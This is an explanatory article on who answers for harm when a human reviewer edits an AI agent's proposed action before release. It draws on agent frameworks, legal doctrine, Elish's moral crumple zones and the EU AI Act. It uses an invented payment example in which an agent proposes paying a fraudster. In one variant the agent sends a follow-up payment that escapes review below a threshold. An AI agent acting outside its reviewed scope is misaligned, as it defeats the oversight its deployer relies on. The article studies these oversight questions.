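# Accountability when a human reviewer edits an AI agent's proposed action

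## What it means to edit an agent's proposed action

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through software tools, such as sending emails, changing database records or making payments. Some of these actions cost money or are hard to undo, so the deployer (the organisation that uses the agent) often has the software pause and show a person, the reviewer, what the agent is about to do. The reviewer can approve the action, stop it, or edit it before it goes ahead. If the reviewer edits it and the result does harm, the harmful action came partly from the agent and partly from the reviewer. This raises the questions of who has to explain the action, who deserves blame for it, and who pays for the harm.

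### How an agent comes to propose an action

A language model only produces text, so it depends on other software to do anything else. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own." In its account, the programmer gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. For a payment tool, the arguments might be a payee, an account number, a sum and a date. Usually, the programmer's software reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then generates its next step. This repeats until the model stops producing tool calls.

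Human review takes place between the agent's request and its execution. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual for a widely used framework for building agents, describes a component that checks each tool call against a policy. If the policy requires a human decision, the component halts the run, saves its state and waits. By default, the reviewer sees the tool's name, the arguments the agent chose and a short description. The reviewer sees the evidence behind those arguments, such as the email from which the agent took an account number, only if the programmer arranges for it.

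The proposed action is a set of fields, so it is easy to change. The reviewer overwrites one value, and the call runs as if the agent had written that value itself.

### The reviewer's choices

LangChain gives the reviewer four options. The reviewer can approve the call, which then runs with the agent's arguments, or edit the arguments before it runs, as in the manual's example of changing an email's recipient. The reviewer can also reject the call, which cancels it, and can give the model a reason. The fourth option, "respond", lets the reviewer answer in place of the tool, and the answer goes back to the model as the tool's result. This suits cases where the agent has a question for a person, such as which budget a purchase belongs to. LangChain warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the model receives the reply as a successful tool result.

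Other software divides the options differently. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, which covers its kit for building agents, lists approval, approval with changes and rejection. A reviewer can also approve a call and skip the question for matching calls in future, or block a call and suggest an alternative. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, the design researcher Yocco presents similar choices to ordinary users as buttons. His example is a travel assistant that responds to a cancelled flight with a four-step plan and the buttons "Proceed with this Plan", "Edit Plan" and "Handle it Myself". He considers such a preview essential for financial transactions of any size. He also suggests that designers aim for users to accept more than 85% of plans without an edit.

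Some systems don't let reviewers edit a proposed action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a run that pauses until somebody approves or rejects the pending call, and mentions no other option. LangChain lets the programmer decide tool by tool. In one of its examples, the reviewer may edit the agent's file-writing calls but can only approve or reject its database commands. A reviewer who dislikes one detail and cannot edit has to reject the whole call and wait for a new one. The agent then writes every version, though perhaps on the reviewer's instructions. The system's design therefore determines whether the reviewer and the agent can write an action jointly.

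### Why an edit is harder to judge

A reviewer who approves an agent's action accepts it unchanged, and one who rejects it stops it. If the reviewer answers in the tool's place, the answer is their own. Any of these decisions can be a mistake, but it is clear what the reviewer decided and about what. This is less clear with an edit, because the final action is partly the agent's and partly the reviewer's. The reviewer wrote the changed part, but they may have kept the rest because they checked it and agreed, or without looking at it.

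Edits also range from fixing a typing error to replacing nearly every argument. In LangChain's default mode, an edit can name a different tool from the one the agent chose, which leaves little of the original proposal. For this reason, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and agents, treats the approval of a modified version as its own kind of event. It adds a flag showing whether the human refined how the same decision was expressed or replaced it with a different decision. Without the flag, both cases would leave records with the same structure.

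The distinction between refining a decision and replacing it is useful, but the protocol leaves its meaning to whoever fills in the yes-or-no flag, and the same edit can fit both descriptions. Suppose a reviewer lowers a payment from 48,000 to 44,000 euros. The reviewer refined the decision if it was "pay this supplier what we owe", but replaced it if it was "pay 48,000 euros".

### A constructed example

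That payment comes from an example used throughout, in which the company and the loss are invented. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a similar real product, an agent that watches a company's inbox for supplier invoices, extracts the amounts, matches each invoice to a known supplier and drafts a purchase invoice. It does not post the invoice to the accounts without human approval, and Microsoft warns that its supplier matches can be wrong. The agent in the example goes one step further and proposes payments.

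The agent proposes to pay a supplier 48,000 euros. The supplier's invoice is for 44,000 euros, and the bank account in the proposal belongs to a fraudster. The reviewer, a clerk in the accounts department, notices the wrong sum and corrects it to 44,000 euros. She leaves the account number as it is and releases the payment, and the company loses 44,000 euros. (How the fraudster's number got into the proposal stays open. It could have come from a forged email or from a tampered supplier record.)

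In this case, the fault lies in the part of the proposal that the clerk left unchanged. Her correction was right and saved money, because the company would have lost 48,000 euros if she had approved the proposal as it was. But the company would have lost nothing if she had rejected it. Her edit can therefore be seen as reducing the loss when compared with approval, or as releasing a fraudulent payment when compared with rejection.

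Small alterations to the story move the fault elsewhere. In all of them the account really is the supplier's.

Suppose first that the clerk means to correct 48,000 euros to 44,000 but types an extra zero and sends 440,000. The fault is then in the part the clerk changed. The agent also made an error, but that error is not in the final action. It matters only because it led the clerk to edit the amount.

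The fault can also lie in the combination of the agent's part and the reviewer's. Suppose a supplier offers a 2% discount for early payment of a 44,000-euro invoice. The agent correctly proposes to pay 43,120 euros on a date before the discount ends. The clerk moves the payment to a date after it ends, perhaps to keep cash in the company a little longer, but leaves the amount unchanged. The supplier is then owed the full 44,000 euros, so the payment is 880 euros short. An investigator who checked separately whether the agent got the amount wrong and whether the clerk got the date wrong might well find no error in either.

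Finally, the fault can lie in a later step. The agent proposes 48,000 euros, the clerk corrects the sum to 44,000, and the right amount reaches the right account. But the agent then compares the payment with its original figure and proposes to send the 4,000 euros it treats as unpaid. LangChain's manual cautions that large edits can lead a model to run a tool several times, so this is plausible. The second payment may also escape review, depending on the set-up. LangChain allows the programmer to pause only those calls whose arguments meet some condition, and if the company reviews only payments above 5,000 euros, this one goes out without review.

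### What "responsible" can mean

People who argue about who is responsible for the lost 44,000 euros may be answering different questions. At least four need separating.

The broadest question is who caused the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a standard test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The account number in the agent's proposal, the clerk's release of the payment and the fraudster's deception all pass the test, because the money would not have moved if any one of them had been missing. The clerk's correction of the sum affected only the size of the loss.

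Deserving blame takes more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of a person who flips a switch and so causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The clerk is in that person's position if her screen did not show the account number and nothing else hinted at fraud. If the screen flagged the number as new and she ignored the warning, she is not. Porter and colleagues add that blame presupposes a failure to meet some duty or standard of care, so it also matters whether checking bank details was part of her job. (The fraudster deserves more blame than anyone, of course. But fraudsters tend to be out of reach, and the dispute is about everybody else.)

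Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what one did, whether or not one must pay for the harm. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates it with a driver who has damaged a parked car. The owner can demand an explanation before blaming anybody, and the explanation may clear the driver, for example, that the steering failed despite careful maintenance or that a child ran into the road. Likewise, the clerk has to explain why she released money to that account, even if her explanation is a good one. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and in which the actor may face consequences. The clerk's forum is probably her employer or an auditor, while the company may have to answer to the supplier and eventually to a court.

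Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Duff also uses the word for moral blame, but only the legal sense matters here. For Duff, someone who is answerable is presumed liable unless they can give a sufficient explanation. But someone who did nothing wrong can also be liable. Porter and colleagues point to vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit. If a court holds the company liable for the clerk's negligence, the company pays even if its managers did everything they should have.

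Only the first of these questions applies to the agent, which can be a cause of the loss. Porter and colleagues argue that it can be neither liable nor blameworthy, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person and because such a system cannot choose to act otherwise. An agent can generate an explanation when asked, but it faces no consequences if the explanation is bad. So calling the final action "partly the agent's" identifies a cause but leaves the other questions open. Blame and liability for the part the reviewer kept can fall only on a person or organisation, or on nobody.

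There are four competing positions on who should be responsible for an edited action. The first is that whoever edits an action and releases it is responsible for all of it, including the part they left unchanged. The second ties responsibility to real control, so that the reviewer does not become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system they had little control over. The third divides responsibility by contribution, so the reviewer answers for the changed part, and the deployer or the developer (the company that built the model or the agent) answers for the unchanged part. The fourth is that the deploying organisation should answer first to whoever was harmed, then work out what its staff and the developer owe.

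## The view that whoever edits and releases the action owns all of it

Under the simplest of the four positions, the clerk who released the payment is responsible for all of it, including the account number that the agent supplied and she left unchanged. People who hold this view can accept that the agent got the number wrong. They argue that a proposal harms nobody until someone releases it, and that by deciding to release this one, she made every part of it hers. Similarly, a manager who rewrites the first paragraph of an assistant's draft letter and sends it is also responsible for the second paragraph.

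On this view, the reviewer is responsible for the whole action. Others may be responsible too, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same thing. Full responsibility is easy to confuse with sole responsibility, and for a time US law on court papers did not distinguish them.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the reviewer having the last word. The clerk released the 44,000 euros after the agent had made its mistake, and she had the proposal in front of her when she decided. But the argument doesn't cover every payment that might follow from her edit. In the variation where the agent then sends a further 4,000 euros, below the review threshold, nobody asked her about the second payment, so she can't own it on the grounds that she released it.

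Having the final decision matters because the clerk could have rejected the agent's proposal, so defenders of full responsibility compare her edit with rejection, not with approval. They have a fairly good reason. In the review software described earlier, a paused call stays paused until someone decides, so no money would have moved if she had done nothing. That reason would not apply if the company had set the agent to pay automatically after an hour without an answer. Her edit would then have reduced a loss that would have happened without her, although she could still have prevented it altogether.

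She was also qualified to judge the proposal, since an accounts clerk knows how to compare an account number with the one on file for a supplier. That comparison would probably have exposed the fraud if the fraudster's number came from a forged email. But if the fraudster had tampered with the supplier record itself, the two numbers would have matched. The premise that she could judge the proposal therefore holds only for the first kind of fraud, though her screen might look the same in both cases.

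The edit also makes it hard for the clerk to claim that she overlooked the payment. She could have clicked "approve" without reading anything, but to change 48,000 to 44,000 she must have read the amount and compared it with something. However, the edit shows only that she paid attention to the amount, and the error was in the account number.

The remaining premises are about the rule's effects. If the clerk must answer for everything she releases, she has more reason to read the parts she leaves unchanged than if she could blame the agent for them. With a single owner, the injured person also has someone to ask, and isn't sent from the clerk to her employer to the developer. In the example, this benefit supports answerability much better than liability, because the clerk can explain why she released the payment but probably can't replace 44,000 euros. The threat of blame also has a limit,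 since it makes her more careful only about things she can check.

### The lawyer's signature

Lawyers have worked under a rule of this kind for decades. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the papers they file in civil cases in the federal trial courts. Richmond (2025) explains the rule in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*. At least one lawyer on the case must sign each paper in their own name. A lawyer who signs or files the paper, or later argues for it, certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments are based on existing law or a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will have after further investigation. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances."

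That certification does not depend on who wrote the draft. A lawyer who rewrites two paragraphs of an AI-written brief and files it certifies the other paragraphs too. Richmond explains that, under the current rules, a filing counts as signed without a handwritten signature if a person authorises it through their own electronic account and their name is in the signature block. A reviewer who presses a button to release an agent's action is doing something quite similar.

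The strongest judicial statement of the idea is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). A lawyer had signed papers alleging forgery, and the trial court found that the allegation had no factual basis and that he hadn't investigated it enough. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the court could penalise him but not his law firm. They reasoned that a signer can't leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because by signing he tells the court that he "personally has applied his own judgment." They described the duty as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" and denied that a filing is a "team effort". They also suggested that a lawyer who knows the whole penalty will fall on him may take more care than one who expects his partners to share it.

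Justice Marshall, the dissenter, agreed that a signature is useful because it identifies one person who can answer questions about a paper, perhaps years after its filing, but he saw no reason why this should protect the firm. He thought a lawyer might even take more care if both he and his firm could be sanctioned for carelessness. The rule has since changed toward his view. The current text, which Richmond quotes, lets a court sanction "any attorney, law firm, or party" that broke the rule or is responsible for the violation. The signer's duty is still personal and can't be delegated. So the profession with perhaps the firmest sign-off rule still holds the signer fully responsible, but no longer holds only the signer responsible.

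The same pattern appears when one lawyer drafts a paper and a colleague signs it. In Richmond's account, the drafter remains responsible, and the signer can't escape responsibility by claiming to be a mere functionary. Local counsel, whom out-of-town firms hire to satisfy a court's admission rules, are not exempt, even though they sometimes act as little more than a "rubber stamp". An agent and its reviewer are in a similar position, except that the deployer or the developer would have to answer for the agent.

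Rule 11 is also less severe than "owns all of it" suggests. Courts judge a lawyer by what the lawyer knew or should have known at the time, and a court that finds a violation may still impose no penalty. Richmond thinks there is a good argument for sparing a lawyer who signed only to help a colleague and had no reason to suspect a problem. Under this standard, the clerk would have to explain the whole payment in every version of the story. She would escape blame if she had checked the account number against a supplier record that someone had secretly altered, but not if she had never checked it.

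Rule 11 can also bind people who, like the clerk, are not lawyers. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court applied an earlier wording of the rule to a company that had signed court papers as a client, and upheld a financial penalty against it. The Court accepted that a reasonable inquiry by a client may differ from one by a lawyer, and the same allowance seems right for an accounts clerk.

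### Signing compared with supervising

The American Bar Association's ethics committee applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory. The committee concluded that lawyers may use such tools but can't hand over their professional judgement to them, and that lawyers must review the output, including its citations, and correct any errors before filing anything in court.

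The committee did not, however, ask lawyers to redo all of the tool's work. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the committee's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared the summaries with the contracts by hand and found them accurate. So a reviewer can be responsible for a part of the work that she properly didn't read. This reasoning suits ordinary mistakes better than fraud. A company could test its payment agent on a thousand old invoices and learn how often it misreads an amount, but learn very little about what the agent does with a forged email.

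The opinion also draws on the rules for supervising other people's work, which are milder than the signature rule. The Association publishes model rules, and each state adopts its own version. Under North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (2006), a firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep its lawyers within the rules, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that the lawyers they supervise comply. Rule 5.3 covers assistants who are not lawyers. In the North Dakota Courts version, a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it or approved it "with knowledge of the specific conduct". A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if they knew of the misconduct in time to prevent or limit the harm and failed to take reasonable action.

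The clerk is responsible for the account number under the signer model because she released it. Under the supervisor model, releasing the payment isn't enough to make her responsible for the agent's error, since she didn't know that the account was a fraudster's. She would be at fault only if her oversight had been unreasonable.

The signature seems the closer comparison for most reviews of a proposed action, because the reviewer sees each action and decides whether it happens, while supervisors don't see every piece of work before it goes out. The comparison weakens as the volume grows, since someone who releases several hundred payments a day may in practice be supervising, even though they formally sign each one. The supervision rules also give managers a duty to have working safeguards, which a bare signature rule leaves out. In the example, that duty belongs to the clerk's employer.

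### What clinicians expect when they sign

Doctors face a similar question with AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten first-year doctors who had used a scribe in simulated orthopaedic ward rounds. First-year doctors write all the ward-round notes at their hospital, and those interviewed expected to be individually responsible for reviewing, editing and approving whatever the scribe produced. One said you need to "go back and review everything before it can be used." They mentioned misspelt drug names, wrong doses and vague follow-up times as errors that somebody would have to catch.

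This is good evidence that junior doctors accept a duty to check, but weaker evidence about blame, because a doctor can accept having to review a note without accepting sole liability when the review fails. The sample was also small, with ten people at one hospital, and no real patient depended on these notes.

One of the ten suggested that a single intern could check and print the notes for everyone, which would free the others for urgent work. This fits badly with the argument for full responsibility, because the person approving a note might not have been at the bedside. Anyone who knows wound care could spot the scribe's "axial dressing" as a mistake for Aquacel, a brand of dressing. But a reader may need to have heard the conversation to notice a wrong but plausible dose. The hospital would have one clear name on every note, but that person could be less able to judge whether the note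 was right.

Bracken and colleagues describe the legal consequences of errors in AI-assisted notes as uncertain once a clinician has accepted the text into the record. They report that guidance from England's National Health Service (April 2026 version) stresses a transparent review process, traceable clinician approval, and clearly defined accountability. These requirements help identify who signed a note, but they don't settle how much responsibility the signer should bear. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Aldhafeeri, 2025) reviewed 38 articles and also found that most existing frameworks define liability for AI errors poorly.

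Radiologists have been divided over who should be responsible when an AI system leads to harm. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, cite a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it between the radiologist and the manufacturer. The survey dates from about 2019 and concerned software that reads images, so it doesn't show what radiologists think about agents today. But it does show that radiologists, who are used to signing their reports, did not all assume that they alone would be responsible.

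### When the reviewer cannot really check

The main objection to full responsibility is that the power to reject is of little use without the time or the information to exercise it. Suppose the clerk has 300 payments to release before the bank's cut-off, and her screen shows the supplier's name and the sum but hides the account number behind a link. She can reject any payment, but she has no practical way of knowing which ones she should reject. Rejecting can also take extra work. Parikh and Lexa describe radiologists who add a statement to their report explaining why they disagree with an AI finding, and note that this can slow the radiologists down and breed resentment. In such a workplace, even a specialist with full authority to overrule the AI can work faster by agreeing with it.

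Defenders reply that a professional who can't check something should refuse to sign it. A lawyer with no time to read a brief shouldn't file it, and calling oneself a rubber stamp is no excuse under Rule 11. Refusing also makes the problem visible to managers. If the clerk releases 300 payments without checking them, her managers will think the process works, but if she releases 80 and sends back the rest as unchecked, they have to hire someone, improve the screen or accept the delay.

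The argument from the power to refuse works better for lawyers than for clerks. A lawyer who refuses to sign can cite a professional duty that a court will enforce, but a clerk who sends back 220 payments has no such duty to cite and may be criticized for her performance. If she would lose her job for refusing, her formal power to say no is little evidence of control, and her position starts to resemble that of the person in Elish's moral crumple zone. Refusal can also hurt third parties. The junior doctors told Bracken and colleagues that nurses and physiotherapists depend on the ward-round notes, so a doctor who withholds an unchecked note leaves them without a written plan.

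Another gap in the reply is that it helps only a reviewer who knows she can't check. When the link is hidden and time is limited, the clerk knows this, and she can fairly be asked to defend releasing the payment anyway. When the supplier record has been tampered with, she makes the comparison, finds a match and has no reason to refuse. It still makes sense to hold her fully answerable in that case, since she can say what she compared and when, but it doesn't make sense to blame her fully.

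### Whether an edit adds to what approval already brings

If releasing an action makes the reviewer responsible for all of it, editing it first seems to make no difference to their responsibility. A clerk who approved the payment of 48,000 euros to the fraudster's account without changes would be responsible for all of it, and so would the clerk who changed the sum first. Rule 11 works this way, since a lawyer certifies a paper by presenting it, regardless of how much of it they changed.

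The clerk is the author of the part she changed. If she had typed 440,000 by mistake, she couldn't have said she had relied on the agent for the figure. But editing one part shouldn't in itself make her more responsible for the parts she kept. Otherwise, a clerk who noticed a wrong sum would take on less risk by approving it unchanged than by correcting it.

But an edit can change what a reasonable check involves. The clerk had just discovered that the proposed sum did not match the supplier's invoice. The wrong sum may have come from a misreading or another document, and the account number may have the same source. A colleague who approved a payment with a correct sum would have had no such warning. If the clerk corrected the figure with the invoice open, she may also have had the supplier's real bank details in front of her. What she learned while editing is a reason to expect more of her,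 and it would count against her at least as heavily if she had noticed the discrepancy and approved the payment without correcting it.

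## The view that responsibility should follow real control

Supporters of a rival view think that a reviewer's blame and liability should depend on how much control she really had, and that the people who designed the system around her should be responsible for whatever she could not control. Once the clerk has corrected the sum, the record shows her name and her change, which can make her look more in control of the payment than she was. Supporters of this view can agree that she must explain why she released the payment, but they deny that releasing it settles how much of the loss is her fault.

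### Elish's accidents

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people near it can similarly absorb blame, but they protect the technology's reputation to their own detriment. An early version of the paper, announced in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* (2016), also called such people "liability sponges".

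One of her cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed and backup pumps started, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

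In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Two pilots then steered against each other without knowing it, because neither could feel the other's inputs through the controls. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model, but had not yet replaced them on this plane. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so a failed handover can only be counted as the pilot's failure.

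Her most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Htin reports in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

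In all three cases, designers, managers and regulators had shaped what the operator could see and do, but public blame fell on the operator. Elish writes that in aviation, "responsibility has not scaled accordingly" as control has spread.

Her claims are more modest than some uses of her phrase suggest. She says that the operators at Three Mile Island helped cause the accident and made it worse, and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't be. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves aside theories of legal liability. As a counterexample, she cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer,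 partly because months of inquiry preceded the publicity.

A few well-known accidents can show that blame is sometimes misplaced, but not how often this happens or what a fair share of blame would be. The claim that responsibility *should* follow control needs a further argument, which two legal writers have tried to make.

### From public blame to legal liability

*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that companies use human supervisors to shield themselves from liability. Its main example is Tesla, whose manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to correct the car at any moment. The warranty and liability terms refer to those instructions. When the software steers the car into a crash, Tesla can argue that the driver caused the harm by failing to step in. When Tschider wrote, Tesla had defeated most of the lawsuits with this defence.

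Tschider wants courts to refuse to enforce contract terms that move liability for an AI system's failures onto an individual person. People can't effectively supervise a system whose workings they can't follow, especially if they tend to trust it. Developers often add a human as a fail-safe without designing the system for one. And a company that can pass its liability to a supervisor has less reason to test its product. Tschider's rule would protect the clerk if someone tried to charge her personally for the loss. It would do less for the clerk's employer, because Tschider distinguishes individuals from "sophisticated" organisations, which are better able to bargain.

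She also proposes a statute requiring developers to make their systems safe on the assumption that nobody will supervise them. A developer could count a human as a safeguard only after showing that it had thoroughly designed the system for that person's use, with an interface that lets them spot dangerous malfunctions and avoid harm. The maker of the payment agent might meet this test if the clerk's screen showed the proposed account number beside the one on file, but would probably fail if the clerk had to click a link to see the number.

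Htin keeps the ordinary law of negligence but asks who could have taken which precaution. He uses the Learned Hand formula, named after the American judge who stated it in 1947. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that one payment in 10,000 goes to a fraudster and the usual loss is 44,000 euros, so the expected loss is 4.40 euros per payment. If comparing two account numbers on the screen costs 50 cents of the clerk's time, she is negligent if she skips it. If the only useful check is a 10-euro phone call to the supplier, she is not negligent for failing to make one every time. But the wrong sum on this invoice was a warning. If it raised the probability of fraud to one in 1,000, the expected loss rose to 44 euros, and the call became worth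 making.

The formula applies to her employer too. A company that makes 50,000 such payments a year can expect to lose 220,000 euros to fraud. If a better screen would prevent half of that and costs 20,000 euros, the company is negligent if it doesn't buy one, whatever the clerk did.

Htin argues that a deployer should count as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. The person, he says, needs training in both how the system works and how it fails. If an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, he would presume the developer negligent unless the developer can show it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* adds that an agent's developer should not escape a finding of negligence merely because the exact path to the harm was new.

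### How much control an edit box gives

An edit box may not resolve these worries, because it can add more to the reviewer's apparent control than to her real control. Besides accepting or refusing a proposal, she can now change the wording of an email or the value in a field. But she can't change the agent's goal or the data it works from, and her edit may not determine what the agent does next. The clerk could correct the account number as well as the sum, but only if she knew the right number. If the fraudster had altered the supplier record, correcting this payment would leave the false number in place for the next invoice. Her employer could still cite her correct change to the sum as proof that a human was in control.

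Elish's account of Three Mile Island supports this argument. The operators there overrode the machine rather than just approving what it was doing, but she still counts them as a moral crumple zone because they acted on the false picture their instruments gave them. A person can intervene in a system, and even decide the outcome, without being in a position to decide well.

The opposite argument is that a reviewer who edits has exercised control, so she fits Elish's description less well than one who only clicks "approve". Elish reports that Tesla proposed in 2015 that drivers "sign off" on automatic lane changes by clicking the turn signal. A driver who does that only approves a decision the car has already made. The clerk, however, determined how much money left the company, and if the invoice she used also showed the supplier's bank details, she could have corrected the account number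 too.

This second argument is the better one where the same information was available for both fields. But where the account number was hidden, or the record she would have checked it against was false, the clerk's control over the sum is little evidence that she controlled the destination. Three Mile Island is an imperfect comparison, because the operators' intervention was itself the mistake, whereas the clerk's correction was right. A closer parallel would be a clerk who changes a correct sum to an incorrect one because her screen shows the wrong invoice total.

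### Five conditions for real control

Elish gives no checklist, but the differences between her cases suggest one. The Therac-25 technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was, but lacked the information or authority to put it right. The Air France pilots had enough information, but the system had left them badly prepared to use it. Adding Htin's concern with the time and effort that checking takes gives five conditions. The reviewer needs:

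- information that would reveal the error
- time to look at it
- the competence to understand it
- the authority to refuse without being punished for it
- an effect on the outcome, so that her decision changes what happens

The table applies them to three versions of the clerk's situation.

| Condition | Number shown beside the one on file; 20 payments | Number behind a link; 300 payments before the bank's cut-off | Supplier record altered; both numbers match |
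|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | Only if she opens each link | No |
| Time | Yes | No | Yes, but a longer look at the screen won't help |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the check she was given |
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Doubtful, if she is criticised for delays | Yes |
| Effect on the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Her decision affects the outcome in every column, because the money moves only if she releases it. The argument for full responsibility relies most on this condition, which does the least to distinguish these situations. On the control view, she deserves substantial blame in the first version, where a glance would have exposed the fraud. In the second, most of the blame shifts to whoever set the workload and designed the screen. In the third, she deserves little or none, unless the wrong sum should have prompted her to call the supplier.

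Authority is harder to judge than it appears in the table. Htin describes social workers who use software to predict risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow it and it turns out to discriminate. A reviewer in this position is allowed to override the software but risks blame either way.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people are bad at overseeing AI systems that advise them because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the advice less in the cases where it would help them most. He concludes that people who know this about themselves should commit in advance to defer to the AI. If he is right, giving a reviewer more power to edit could make some decisions worse, and an edit would not prove that the reviewer was competent. His argument is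 weaker where the danger is fraud, since a clerk who had committed to defer to the agent would have sent the full 48,000 euros.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already requires something close to these conditions for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. The measures required depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

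Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Htin objects that laws of this kind require an overseer to be present but don't ensure that the overseer is capable of overseeing. The objection is slightly overstated for Article 14, which lists several capacities an overseer needs. But neither provision mentions time. A company could give its reviewers training, a clear screen and an override button, and still assign them 300 cases an hour. Arguably, "support" includes a manageable workload, though this isn't explicit in the text.

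Article 14 also doesn't make the overseer liable. Its duties fall mainly on the developer, so it fits the control view better than the view that whoever approves an action is responsible for the result. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the clerk's employer would probably not have to follow these rules. They are still a useful standard for judging whether the employer gave her real control.

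### The SCHUFA ruling and the small edit

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice decided a case (C-634/21) about a related problem, in which a human formally makes a decision that a machine has largely determined. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, how it had arrived at hers. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

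The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

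The ruling concerns the rights of the person being scored, not whether a bank employee deserves blame for a bad refusal. It also wouldn't cover a payment to a supplier company, because that isn't a decision about an individual. But it focuses on the point at which the outcome is largely fixed rather than on the person who formally decides, and the control view recommends the same focus.

The Court did not consider edited decisions, but its reasoning suggests that a small edit would not turn a machine's decision into a human one. Suppose a bank's agent proposes to refuse a loan because of a low score, and an employee softens the wording of the letter. The refusal still rests on the score. The same is true if the agent proposes a loan at 9% interest and the employee, out of habit, makes it 8.9%. The case would be different if she read the applicant's payslips, concluded that the score was out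 of date and granted the loan.

The size of the edit, though, is a poor guide to who controlled the decision. If the employee reads the payslips, weighs them against the score and decides that the refusal was right, a human has made the decision without editing anything. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A bank would not meet this standard merely by requiring staff to change one word in every letter.

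### Whether the view excuses careless reviewers

If responsibility depends on control, a reviewer might seem to gain by exercising as little control as possible. For example, a clerk who never opens the link to the account number could claim that she lacked information.

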